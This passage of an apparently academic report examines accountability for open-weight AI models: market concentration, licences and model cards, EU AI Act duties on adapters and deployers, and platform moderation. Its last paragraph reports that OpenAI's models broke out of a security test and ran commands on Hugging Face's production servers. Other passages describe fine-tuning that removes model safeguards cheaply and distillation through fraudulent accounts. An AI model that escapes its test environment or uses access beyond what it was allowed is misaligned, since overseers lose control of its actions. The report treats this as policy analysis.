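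More researchers examined DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of its performance on clinical cases, most of them published after hospitals had begun using it, but none evaluated a system that one of the hospitals had deployed. The researchers who ran these studies tested DeepSeek in other specialties and for other purposes, so a hospital could not rely on their results to show that its own assistant was safe.

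### Who controls what an open model needs

Another objection is that even a very open model leaves its users dependent on a few large companies, as David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2023 and again in 2024. Training a large model, or running it for many users, takes expensive computing power that most people who download the weights do not have. Companies can also use open releases to set the standards that others build to, and benefit from the unpaid work of outside contributors. The NTIA quotes the 2023 paper in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights. The agency warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is while a few companies still controlled most of the chips and skilled staff.

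Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have tried to measure this concentration. They collected over 13,000 public documents, such as news stories and press releases, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. They then calculated each company's share $s_i$ of the relationships in a given part of the industry, and summed the squares:

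$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If $n$ companies had equal shares, $H$ would be $1/n$, so $1/H$ is the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the industry | Companies in the data | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |

Computing is the most concentrated of the three, as Widder and colleagues would expect. But the figures count documented relationships, not sales, and the search started from 36 model developers, so companies that get heavy press coverage look more central. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures only partly agree. The top tenth of companies increased its share of relationships, but the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same level of concentration also rose, which would normally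 suggest less concentration.

Taboga's figures show competition increasing among models while spending on chips kept growing. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, the closed models of the four leading American labs fell from 64% of usage in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their total usage still grew almost fortyfold because the market expanded so fast. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled, from $44 billion to $82 billion. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, so its figures exaggerate the change in the wider market, but they do show that open models can take a lot of business from closed ones. Proponents of the argument from power tend to understate this.

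Taboga explains the pattern by noting that customers mostly buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. Customers also need software that connects the model to tools and current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and promises about reliability and data handling. Publishing the weights provides none of these. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its capacity within days, and it had to stop accepting new subscribers a week before the weights came out. Once the weights were public, any company with enough chips could offer the model, so publication can relieve this kind of shortage.

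A company may profit from giving a model's weights away if it sells the other parts of the service. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. The Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, whose income from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. Sharma, a law professor, compares this with Huawei and ZTE's sale of telephone networks to developing countries on cheap Chinese state credit, which left buyers dependent on the supplier for whatever they needed next. She thinks users of Chinese models could likewise come to depend on the next release and on the chips, software and trained engineers that go with it.

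She accepts that the comparison has limits. A country keeps the weights it has downloaded, and a ministry that can move to an American model next quarter is not yet dependent. The risk of dependence grows if its staff and software become so specialised in one family of models that switching becomes too expensive.

Dependence weakens accountability because a customer who can't leave has little power to demand answers. But a paid service also gives the customer a company to complain to. A clinic that rents the model from a cloud provider has a contract and perhaps a guarantee, while one that downloads the weights for free has neither. Large providers are also easier for a regulator to find than thousands of small developers who adapt the model. Concentrated power is therefore most worrying where a company controls something essential and no court or regulator can question how it uses that control.

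Haese and Peukert add some evidence that large companies do not necessarily crowd out independent work. They studied 13,740 open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After a new company began contributing to a project, contributions from other outsiders rose and stayed higher over the following year. Companies may prefer projects that are already growing, so their arrival may not have caused all of the increase. Contributors also don't necessarily gain influence as their numbers grow. When the company behind the search software Elasticsearch changed its licence in 2021, contributors could not stop it, but some left and built an alternative from the existing code. Users of an open model can similarly build their own version from the published one.

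### Public computing and public institutions

One response is to build public services around open models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that weights do nothing until someone pays to run, adapt and maintain them, which only a few organisations can currently afford. They want governments to fund this work as well as training. They would also guarantee broad access, place the models and infrastructure under institutions that answer to the public, and encourage or require private companies to make commitments on openness and safety.

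Releasing more models may not be enough to create accountability if few people use the most open ones. In May 2025, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had about six million monthly downloads, while a similar-sized version of the fully open OLMo 2 had only 29,000. OLMo gives an investigator far more to examine, including its training data, but few of the systems that could harm someone would have used it.

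In the clinic case, a public host could fill some of the gaps by recording which version answered each question, keeping the logs where the clinic couldn't delete them, and reporting to an independent auditor. But the patient's messages would then leave the clinic's machines, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing an open model. The clinic would still have to explain why it let the assistant advise patients without a doctor.

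Publicly funded computers alone would not achieve this, because accountability depends on how an institution is run. A state laboratory that kept no logs would be no more accountable than a private one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. The lasting ones tended to have monitors who answered to the users, penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. An AI service with these features would have a forum and consequences, which publication does not provide. However, Ostrom's communities had clear boundaries, while anyone can download a published model without joining a community. Her rules could work for a shared computing centre or hosting service, but are hard to apply to copies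 of the weights that people have downloaded.

Tan and colleagues answer the objection that the market already provides cheap access by saying that companies can withdraw it whenever they like. They agree that regulation is essential, but say it does little to guarantee that people can use AI. They take most seriously the worry that public projects will be slow, wasteful or captured by special interests, and answer it with successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory CERN. Those examples show that public institutions can build excellent technology, but they are less reassuring about a field where the leading models change every few months. A public service could avoid competing to build the leading models by hosting good open models that others have trained, which would cost much less than training its own.

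A government that runs an AI service must let someone else judge it. If the same ministry hosts a clinic's AI assistant and investigates complaints about it, patients may be no better off than if a private company ran the assistant.

### What open weights add to an investigation

Defenders of openness can accept most of this and still argue that published weights make accountability easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that open weights let more people study a model and test it for weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues stripped the safeguards from 21 open models and published the unflattering results without needing any developer's permission. Outsiders can query a closed model through its interface, but they usually can't examine its internals, and the company can revoke their access.

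Open weights also let customers check on the companies that host a model. A host can save money by quietly serving a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit of services offering Meta's Llama models, in which a third of the services differed from the published weights. Some differences may have had innocent technical causes. Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so its customers depend much more on the provider's word.

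*API-TAIL* (2026) explains how such an audit can work. The auditor sends questions to the host, then runs the published model locally to see how likely it would have been to produce each answer. Too many unlikely answers suggest that the host is using something else. This is harder if the host substitutes another model only some of the time. Suppose it does so for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests, and each substituted answer gives it away with probability $q$. The chance that the auditor notices nothing in $m$ answers is $(1-\varepsilon q)^m$. To reduce that chance to $\delta$, the auditor needs about

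$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

answers, a formula that also appears in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). If the host cheats on a tenth of requests and half the substituted answers give it away, about 60 questions are enough for a 95% chance of catching it. If it cheats on one request in a hundred, the auditor needs about 600, and more in practice to rule out false alarms. An audit like this can identify a dishonest host, though it shows what the host is serving now and not what it served on the day a patient got bad advice.

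Many of the clinic's problems would remain if it had rented a closed model. The investigator would still have to find out what instructions the clinic had given the assistant and who had approved it. Establishing which version the clinic had used might be even harder, since a provider can replace a hosted model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But the provider would probably have logs, and the clinic would have a contract with it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for businesses in general. An adopter of open weights controls when the version changes, but takes over deployment and maintenance from the provider.

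Some workshop participants did not want open models held to higher ethical expectations than closed ones. That is fair for the clinic's own duties, because it should test the assistant and keep records whichever kind of model it chooses, and careless use is no worse under an open licence. The request is less convincing for safeguards against deliberate misuse, because developers can repair these after release only if the model is closed.

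The best reason to value open weights is that they make other evidence more useful. Suppose a court obtains the clinic's logs, its instructions and the adapted model. The investigator can then rerun the patient's conversation many times and change one thing at a time. With invented results, the share of answers that leave out the warning might look like this:

| | Original model | Adapted model |
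|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1% | 3% |
| Told to keep answers short | 4% | 30% |

Fine-tuning alone adds two percentage points and the instruction alone adds three. If the two effects only added up, the assistant would omit the warning 6% of the time. It actually omits it 30% of the time, so most of the danger comes from the combination. The software company could truthfully say that its fine-tuning did little harm in its own tests, and the clinic could say the same of its instruction if it had tried it only on the original model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that risks like this, which come from the interaction between different suppliers' work, may not appear until someone uses the finished system. It adds that suppliers often keep what they know about risks to themselves, so the clinic may not have known about the danger.

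The investigator could run this experiment on a closed model only if the provider cooperated or still offered the same version. If the model is open, they can fill in the left-hand column as soon as they have the conversation and the instruction. For the right-hand column, they need the adapted model exactly as it was on that Saturday. If the software company has since overwritten it, they cannot recover it from the model the original developer published.

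## Use restrictions and documentation that travel with a model

A developer that publishes a model can still try to control its use by contract, releasing the weights under a licence that lets people copy and change them only if they avoid certain uses. The licence also requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions, because otherwise the restrictions would bind only the people who got the model directly from the developer.

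### What the licences ask for

BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote one of the best-known licences of this kind, Open RAIL-M (RAIL is short for Responsible AI Licence). It bans 13 kinds of use, including impersonating people without their consent, making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and giving medical advice. Anyone who modifies the model can release their version under different terms, but those terms must include the bans. To close two loopholes, the licence counts offering the model over the internet as distributing it, and counts a new model trained on its outputs to behave similarly as a modified version.

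Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lists the banned uses in a separate policy that is part of the agreement. A company that uses Llama's outputs to train a model it distributes must begin the new model's name with "Llama". According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's terms have also withheld the multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU, except as end users of someone else's product.

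Apache 2.0, a permissive licence written for software, bans no uses. It was the most common licence among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, appearing on 223 of them, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| | Open RAIL-M | Llama 4 | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
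| Banned uses | 13, in the licence itself | In an attached policy | None |
| What adapters must pass on | The licence, and the bans as an enforceable term | The licence, a notice and "Built with Llama" | The licence and notices |
| Very large companies | No special rule | Need permission above 700 million monthly users | No special rule |
| Developer's stated response to misuse | May restrict use remotely | May end the licence, after which the user must delete the model | None |

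Some leading models of 2026 have terms that fit none of these columns. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls the licence for Kimi K3 a modified MIT licence. The new licence requires hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Both clauses concern credit and money, so a criminal with no revenue could use the models without breaking either.

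### Why banning uses conflicts with open source

The Open Source Initiative's definition bars licences from discriminating against any field of endeavour, so an open-source developer cannot exclude the police or weapons makers. This rule lets a programmer combine fifty open-source components without checking fifty lists of banned uses. The Initiative holds that Meta's Llama licences fail its definition. Responsible AI Licenses, the project behind the RAIL family, concedes that its own licences fail too, but still calls them "open" because they allow reuse and sale for any purpose they don't specifically prohibit. The EU's exemption for open models is more lenient and allows some proportionate safety restrictions.

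A developer that releases a model under the Apache licence gives up any contractual right to object to how the model is used, and cannot easily regain it through a separate policy. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache alongside a usage policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence overrides such a policy, because Apache grants broad rights without requiring users to accept further terms and already lists every condition on redistribution. Alibaba also doesn't mention the policy in Qwen's model cards, so many users will never see it.

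A developer that bans uses gives up the open-source label and makes the model harder to combine with copyleft software, whose licences forbid extra restrictions. Its bans can also stop good uses. Under Open RAIL-M, the clinic whose assistant recommended ibuprofen would have broken the licence by putting the assistant online, but so would a clinic that had tested its assistant for a year and had a doctor check every answer. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, thought the drafting left it unclear whether BigScience mainly wanted to express ethical concern or meant to act against misuse.

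### Whether the terms bind anyone

A licence can bind people through copyright or contract. Copyright is the stronger basis, because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission and has to accept the conditions attached to it, even if they never dealt with the owner. American courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way. But copyright requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues think model weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question.

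If weights are not protected, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Meta asks users to click "I Accept", which helps establish agreement. But someone who gets Llama from a developer who adapted it and removed the terms hasn't clicked anything, and American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. One careless developer can therefore leave everyone who later gets the model from them not bound by the terms.

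### How often the terms survive

AI-specific licences, such as Llama's and the RAIL family, rarely survive when programmers build applications on published models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 0.4% of applications kept the AI-specific licence of the model they used. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 4.2% in a different sample of 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In that sample, permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. Of 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a list of banned uses, 314 had dropped its licence.

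These figures probably overstate how many people break the terms. The researchers compared licence labels and identified applications by code that loads a model, but many such applications contain no copy of the weights. A programmer can also put their own code under Apache while the model keeps its own licence. The figures do show that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn that the licence of the model it uses bans some uses.

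Many licence terms may be lost because developers don't know about them. Applications kept a model's copyleft licence 39% of the time, roughly nine times as often as they kept an AI-specific one. Software companies have long used tools that warn them about copyleft components, but Jewitt and colleagues found none that follows a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. Developers neglect even the simple requirements of permissive licences. The audit *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label did not include the licence text. When models included both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on them kept the notice.

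Terms seem to last longer when people adapt one model to make another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 320,065 links between a model on Hugging Face and a model adapted from it, and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them. That average includes the permissive licences, which are the majority, so restrictive ones may change more often. The changes were mostly from licences such as Llama's, Google's Gemma terms and OpenRAIL to permissive or copyleft ones.

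The model card for FuseChat-Llama-3.1 gives the licence as Apache 2.0, although its developers built the model from Llama 3.1, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) treats it as still subject to Meta's terms. Other developers who adapt Meta's models do what Meta asks. The developers of Bode, a version of Llama 2, published the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, which repeats Meta's bans under the new model's name.

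### Models behind a cloud service

A programmer who uses a hosted model receives answers and may never see the model's licence. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor used through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Kimi K2.5's licence requires large commercial products to credit the model. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) recounts that an independent developer discovered the connection within hours from data that Cursor's service sent back. Cursor's co-founder called the omission a mistake, Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised partnership, and the companies apparently settled the matter between themselves.

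More than a million people used Cursor every day, and they couldn't comply with restrictions on a model they didn't know they were using. Hosts can do better by directing customers to each model's terms. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to the licence and use policy of each model the company offers, but leaves customers responsible for complying. The customers' own users still depend on the customers to tell them about these terms.

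### Why breaches rarely reach a court

A developer has to discover a breach before it can act. Yuskeselieva cites a 2025 technique that can test through a hosted interface whether one model derives from another, with 90 to 95% precision. This would help Moonshot find products that use Kimi without credit, but it does not reveal what people ask the model to do. BigScience reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no connection to a copy running on someone else's computer. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives an email address for reporting violations, so Meta depends on reports from people who notice a violation and know that Llama is involved.

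Even a developer that knows about a breach has little to gain from suing. Meta would have to bring the case in California and would struggle to prove a financial loss on a model it gives away. If it won, the user would have to delete the model but could quickly download another copy. Jewitt and colleagues' examples of enforcement concern copying and credit. An Italian court held that a company that ignored the conditions of a permissive software licence lost the licence's protection, and a Danish rights holders' group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of pirated books. In both cases the rights holder's own interests were at stake, whereas the person harmed by a banned use of a model is usually not a party to the licence.

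A ban on medical advice is a promise to the developer, so the clinic's patient, as a stranger to that contract, normally could not sue over a breach. Meta's licence also requires users to cover any claim that a third party brings against Meta over their use of Llama. If the clinic had used Llama and the patient had sued Meta, the clinic would have had to pay. In Bovens's terms, the licence makes the clinic answerable to Meta, which has no particular reason to ask questions, and gives the patient no forum.

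Hugging Face can enforce a licence more easily than a court can. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) quotes the company's policy of restricting content that violates an applicable licence. Under that policy, Hugging Face could take down an adapted model whose developer had removed the original use restrictions. This would protect future downloaders but not affect private copies.

### What model cards leave out

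In their position paper, Chae and colleagues also examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models. Almost all had a model card and 85% named a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The researchers counted 75.2% as having some safety content, probably an overestimate because they searched for keywords. Their terms for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that described a model's coding capabilities could count as covering these risks. Popular models were no better documented than others, and the amount of safety information depended mainly on which company had made the model.

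Chae and colleagues found two main gaps in model cards. Developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested for such content or when the model failed, so a company building a product cannot repeat the test. Developers also rarely disclose which other models influenced theirs, for example by generating its training data or grading its answers. As a result, people who adapt the model can't tell where its behavior came from, and a company that uses one model to check another may not know that both learned the same mistake from a common source.

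One proposal links three documents: a new safety card, a standard use policy and a revised Apache licence. The card would list the model's ancestors, the feedback used to train it, and how it responded to direct, disguised and repeated harmful requests. It would also record how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. Anyone who changed the model would have to update or replace the card. The use policy would list the banned uses, and the licence would make those bans binding and let the developer terminate it for a serious breach.

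The revised licence would cover any rights the developer has in the model, not just copyright, which partly addresses the doubt about weights. But it could no longer be open source, because it would include Meta's list of banned uses. The draft is also weaker than Open RAIL-M in one respect, because adapters must give recipients a copy of the licence but don't have to write the bans into their own agreements.

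Critics of compulsory disclosure object that nutrition labels and privacy notices cost money to produce but seldom benefit consumers. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for developers with the skill to use them. That is fair for a company building a medical product, but less so for the many hobbyists who publish adapted models. Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of adapted models had cards labeled as automatically generated. A template several pages long would require the most additional work from people who now write little or no documentation.

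Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare and suggest that platforms apply pressure in other ways. Platforms could require people to acknowledge the safety card before downloading a model, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Nobody has yet shown that these measures reduce misuse, and Chae and colleagues call for studies to test whether they do.

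### What documentation adds without enforcement

Many readers of a model card want to avoid mistakes, unlike the people bans are aimed at, who may want to break them. Suppose the original developer of the clinic's model had reported on the model card that it left out drug warnings more often when told to keep answers short. The software company would have had a reason to test for this before selling the assistant, even without the threat of a lawsuit. After the accident, the card would also have helped an investigator decide what to test and shown what the company could have known.

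Some licences try to ensure that this information reaches the people who need it. The licence of BigCode, the project that made StarCoder, is reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB. It requires anyone who adapts the model to keep the existing documentation and to document their own changes to "the same or better quality". BigCode would have as much trouble enforcing this as BigScience would have enforcing its bans, but a customer can insist on documentation directly. The clinic could refuse to pay for an assistant that came without a model card, or make the software company promise in the sales contract that the card was accurate. If that promise turned out to be false, the clinic would have a claim against the company.

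## Legal duties on those who host, adapt and deploy open models

A careful buyer can require documentation in a sales contract, but many buyers won't think to do so, and the people a product harms are not parties to the contract. Legislators can instead impose duties on the companies that host, adapt and deploy a model. Some opponents of release restrictions think such duties are enough, and that the law should not regulate publication.

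### The case for regulating use

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), writing for the Abundance Institute in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, argue that every risk the agency asked about would come from somebody using a model, and that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose technology in advance. They think regulators should act on particular uses, because regulators learn most about a harm by looking at the use that causes it.

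Existing law also covers many of these harms. A lender that discriminates against racial minorities breaks the law whether it uses a foundation model or a spreadsheet. Such laws apply equally to open and closed models, and punish the wrongdoer rather than the maker of the tool. Chilson and Whitehair compare models to electricity. Governments regulate power stations for the dangers of generating power, have separate rules for wiring and appliances, and do not expect power companies to stop customers from broadcasting lies.

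Enforcement against identifiable firms supports these duties. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged that its automated lending decisions had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending law, which applies whether or not the model's weights are public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

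### Where rules on use fall short

The comparison with electricity fails for dangerous capabilities, because a power company can disconnect a customer and nobody can copy electricity and give it to a stranger. Explosives are a closer comparison for a model that can build cyberattacks. Most governments control who may buy explosives and also punish bombers.

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught. Authorities can locate a bank and revoke its licence, but they may be unable to trace someone running a private copy of a model in another country.

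Even an identifiable company can pay only what it has. If a company with assets $A$ has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a start-up with €2 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing €1 billion of harm. The expected harm is €10 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only €20,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers inspected what they covered.

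Chilson and Whitehair see acting after harm occurs as an advantage, because courts then have facts instead of predictions. This argument is persuasive for lending, where a court can order compensation and make the lender fix its system, but much less persuasive for a pandemic.

A legislator can combine mandatory safety tests for some models with rules on use. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by a supporter of open weights, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei also supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If only those models had to be tested, most open models would face only rules on use.

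### Dividing the work among four roles

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and charities, worked out a division of responsibilities at a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, list 15 measures and name who should take the lead on each. Some measures have several leads:

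| Role | Measures it leads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 | Safety evaluations, guidance for adapters, staged release |
| Application developer | 6 | Monitoring use, labelling AI-generated content |
| Host | 5 | Moderating uploaded models, suspending accounts |
| Adapter | 1 | Safety measures for a particular use |

The workshop assigned most of the work to developers, although they can't track a model once people download it. Adapters lead on only one measure and support the developer on several others, even though they can undo the developer's safeguards in minutes. Srikumar and colleagues expect adapters may need closer attention from policymakers as their part of the industry matures.

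They also distinguish misuse from reckless use, such as putting an untested model into a product. Guidance and product-safety rules can reduce recklessness because companies usually want their products to work. Deliberate misuse may need other defences, such as security checks at biological laboratories.

All 15 measures are voluntary, and none is assigned to organisations that buy a finished application. A bank or hospital is treated as a user, even though it decides what the application is for and whether a person checks the results. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives such organisations duties.

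### When an adapter takes on a developer's duties

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Someone who adapts a model can therefore become responsible for a model, a system, or both.

For models, the European Commission uses a compute test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an adapter becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, and fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters $N$ unchanged, so the test depends on the number of training tokens, $D$:

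$$D_{\text{adapter}} > \tfrac{1}{3} D_{\text{original}}$$

If the developer trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the adapter would have to train it on more than 5 trillion. The longest retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 1/16,000 of that amount.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a blind spot because the most dangerous changes can be among the cheapest. He cites an experiment that used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undermine the safeguards of one of its closed models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. An adapter could do the same to an open model while staying far below the threshold.

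The test is stricter if the adapter doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the replacement thresholds as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. The example model took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so the lower threshold applies. An adapter who could not know or estimate that figure would reach the threshold at about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A developer's secrecy can therefore add to an adapter's legal duties, though most fine-tuning uses far fewer than 80 billion tokens.

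For systems, the duties depend on purpose. A company that turns a downloaded model into a tool for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, however little training it did. It must manage risks, document the system, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Under Article 25, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, others can also become providers by putting their name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original developer usually keeps the duties for the model itself, but PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for developers that explicitly exclude the EU market.

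These rules cover a company that sells hiring software, but not a hobbyist who modifies a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests and posts the result, because the hobbyist has neither trained on trillions of tokens nor offered a high-risk product. Casper and colleagues found thousands of such variants. They matter more for deliberate misuse than most commercial adaptations do.

### What adapters can demand from developers

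The provider of a high-risk system needs information that may be held only by the model's developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that summer, specifies some of the help that must be given. When someone becomes the new provider of a system under Article 25, the original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

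Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models are open. Breaching either paragraph can now lead to fines.

This fits badly with open release. The open-source exemption excuses many developers from preparing information for companies that build on their models, and developers often don't know who has downloaded their models. Read literally, the paragraph could require them to sign agreements with strangers. A court might decide that posting a file for anyone to download does not make the developer a "supplier", or that a licence with good documentation is a sufficient agreement. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and could settle the question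 in them.

### What deployers must do, and when

The AI Act places the same duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems whether or not the underlying model is open. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and report serious incidents. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must also assess the effects on people's rights before they use the system.

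The 2026 amendments postponed most of this:

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency calls | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
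| Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Amendments to the EU AI Act gave providers of older systems four extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* points out that deployers got no grace period for their own disclosures. The amendments also relaxed the duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

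The high-risk duties have not begun, so they have no enforcement record, and they will take effect gradually. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system sold before the relevant date is exempt unless somebody substantially modifies it, though the exemption does not cover systems for public authorities. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without complying. Open weights would make this easier, because the vendor can keep its own copy of the model unchanged. The exemption gives companies an incentive to keep using old models, including models with known faults.

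Supervision is also more divided for open models. The EU's AI Office now has sole authority over most systems built by the company that made the underlying model. When one company publishes a model and an unrelated company builds a system with it, the AI Office supervises the model and national authorities usually supervise the system. If the system fails because of how the two interact, the authorities will have to share information.

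### Removing harmful models

A cloud company that runs an open model has the same control over its customers as a developer that hosts its own model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists limits on how fast customers can send requests as one of these controls. A platform that only distributes the model's files has much less control.

Srikumar and colleagues want platforms to take reports, review suspect models and enforce their terms consistently. They also suggest that platforms check the documentation of some models before upload, but warn that this could slow developers who publish frequent updates and turn a neutral platform into a publisher. The number of models is another problem, since Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025.

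The EU's new ban gives platforms a clearer reason to act on sexual deepfakes. It covers AI systems designed to produce them, and systems that foreseeably produce them without "significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests and filtering outputs. For open systems, the ban is therefore partly a condition on release. But it does not define a significant modification. If a few minutes of fine-tuning counts as significant, the ban does not cover an image generator whose developer has added refusals, even if anyone can quickly remove them.

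A ban on one site can leave many such models available elsewhere. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. The ban made the models harder for casual visitors to Civitai to find, but the number of uploads does not show whether people made fewer deepfakes.

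Action against deployers has also had some effect. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites in 2024. Within a year, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. A user could still switch to another site or run an open model at home.

### Customer checks and logs

Truth on the Market explains that companies that provide access to models are well placed to stop misuse because they see payments, connections and request patterns that a regulator never sees. It cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

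The case also shows how hard such checks are. The labs averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like ordinary customer use, so Anthropic had to connect the accounts. The checks failed to keep the labs out, but the records let Anthropic work out afterwards what had happened.

The law requires few checks of this kind. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models, but it had not adopted the rule when the administration changed. November's chip rule requires some data centres to check who owns their customers, but not what the customers do with a model. In the EU, the Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

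A duty to log every conversation would help investigators, but it would also create a store of medical questions and business secrets that could be exposed. Even an experienced host can lose control of its systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and ran commands on its production servers. A narrower duty would require hosts to keep account details, model versions and signs of abuse, and to save full conversations only when a customer asks or a serious incident occurs.

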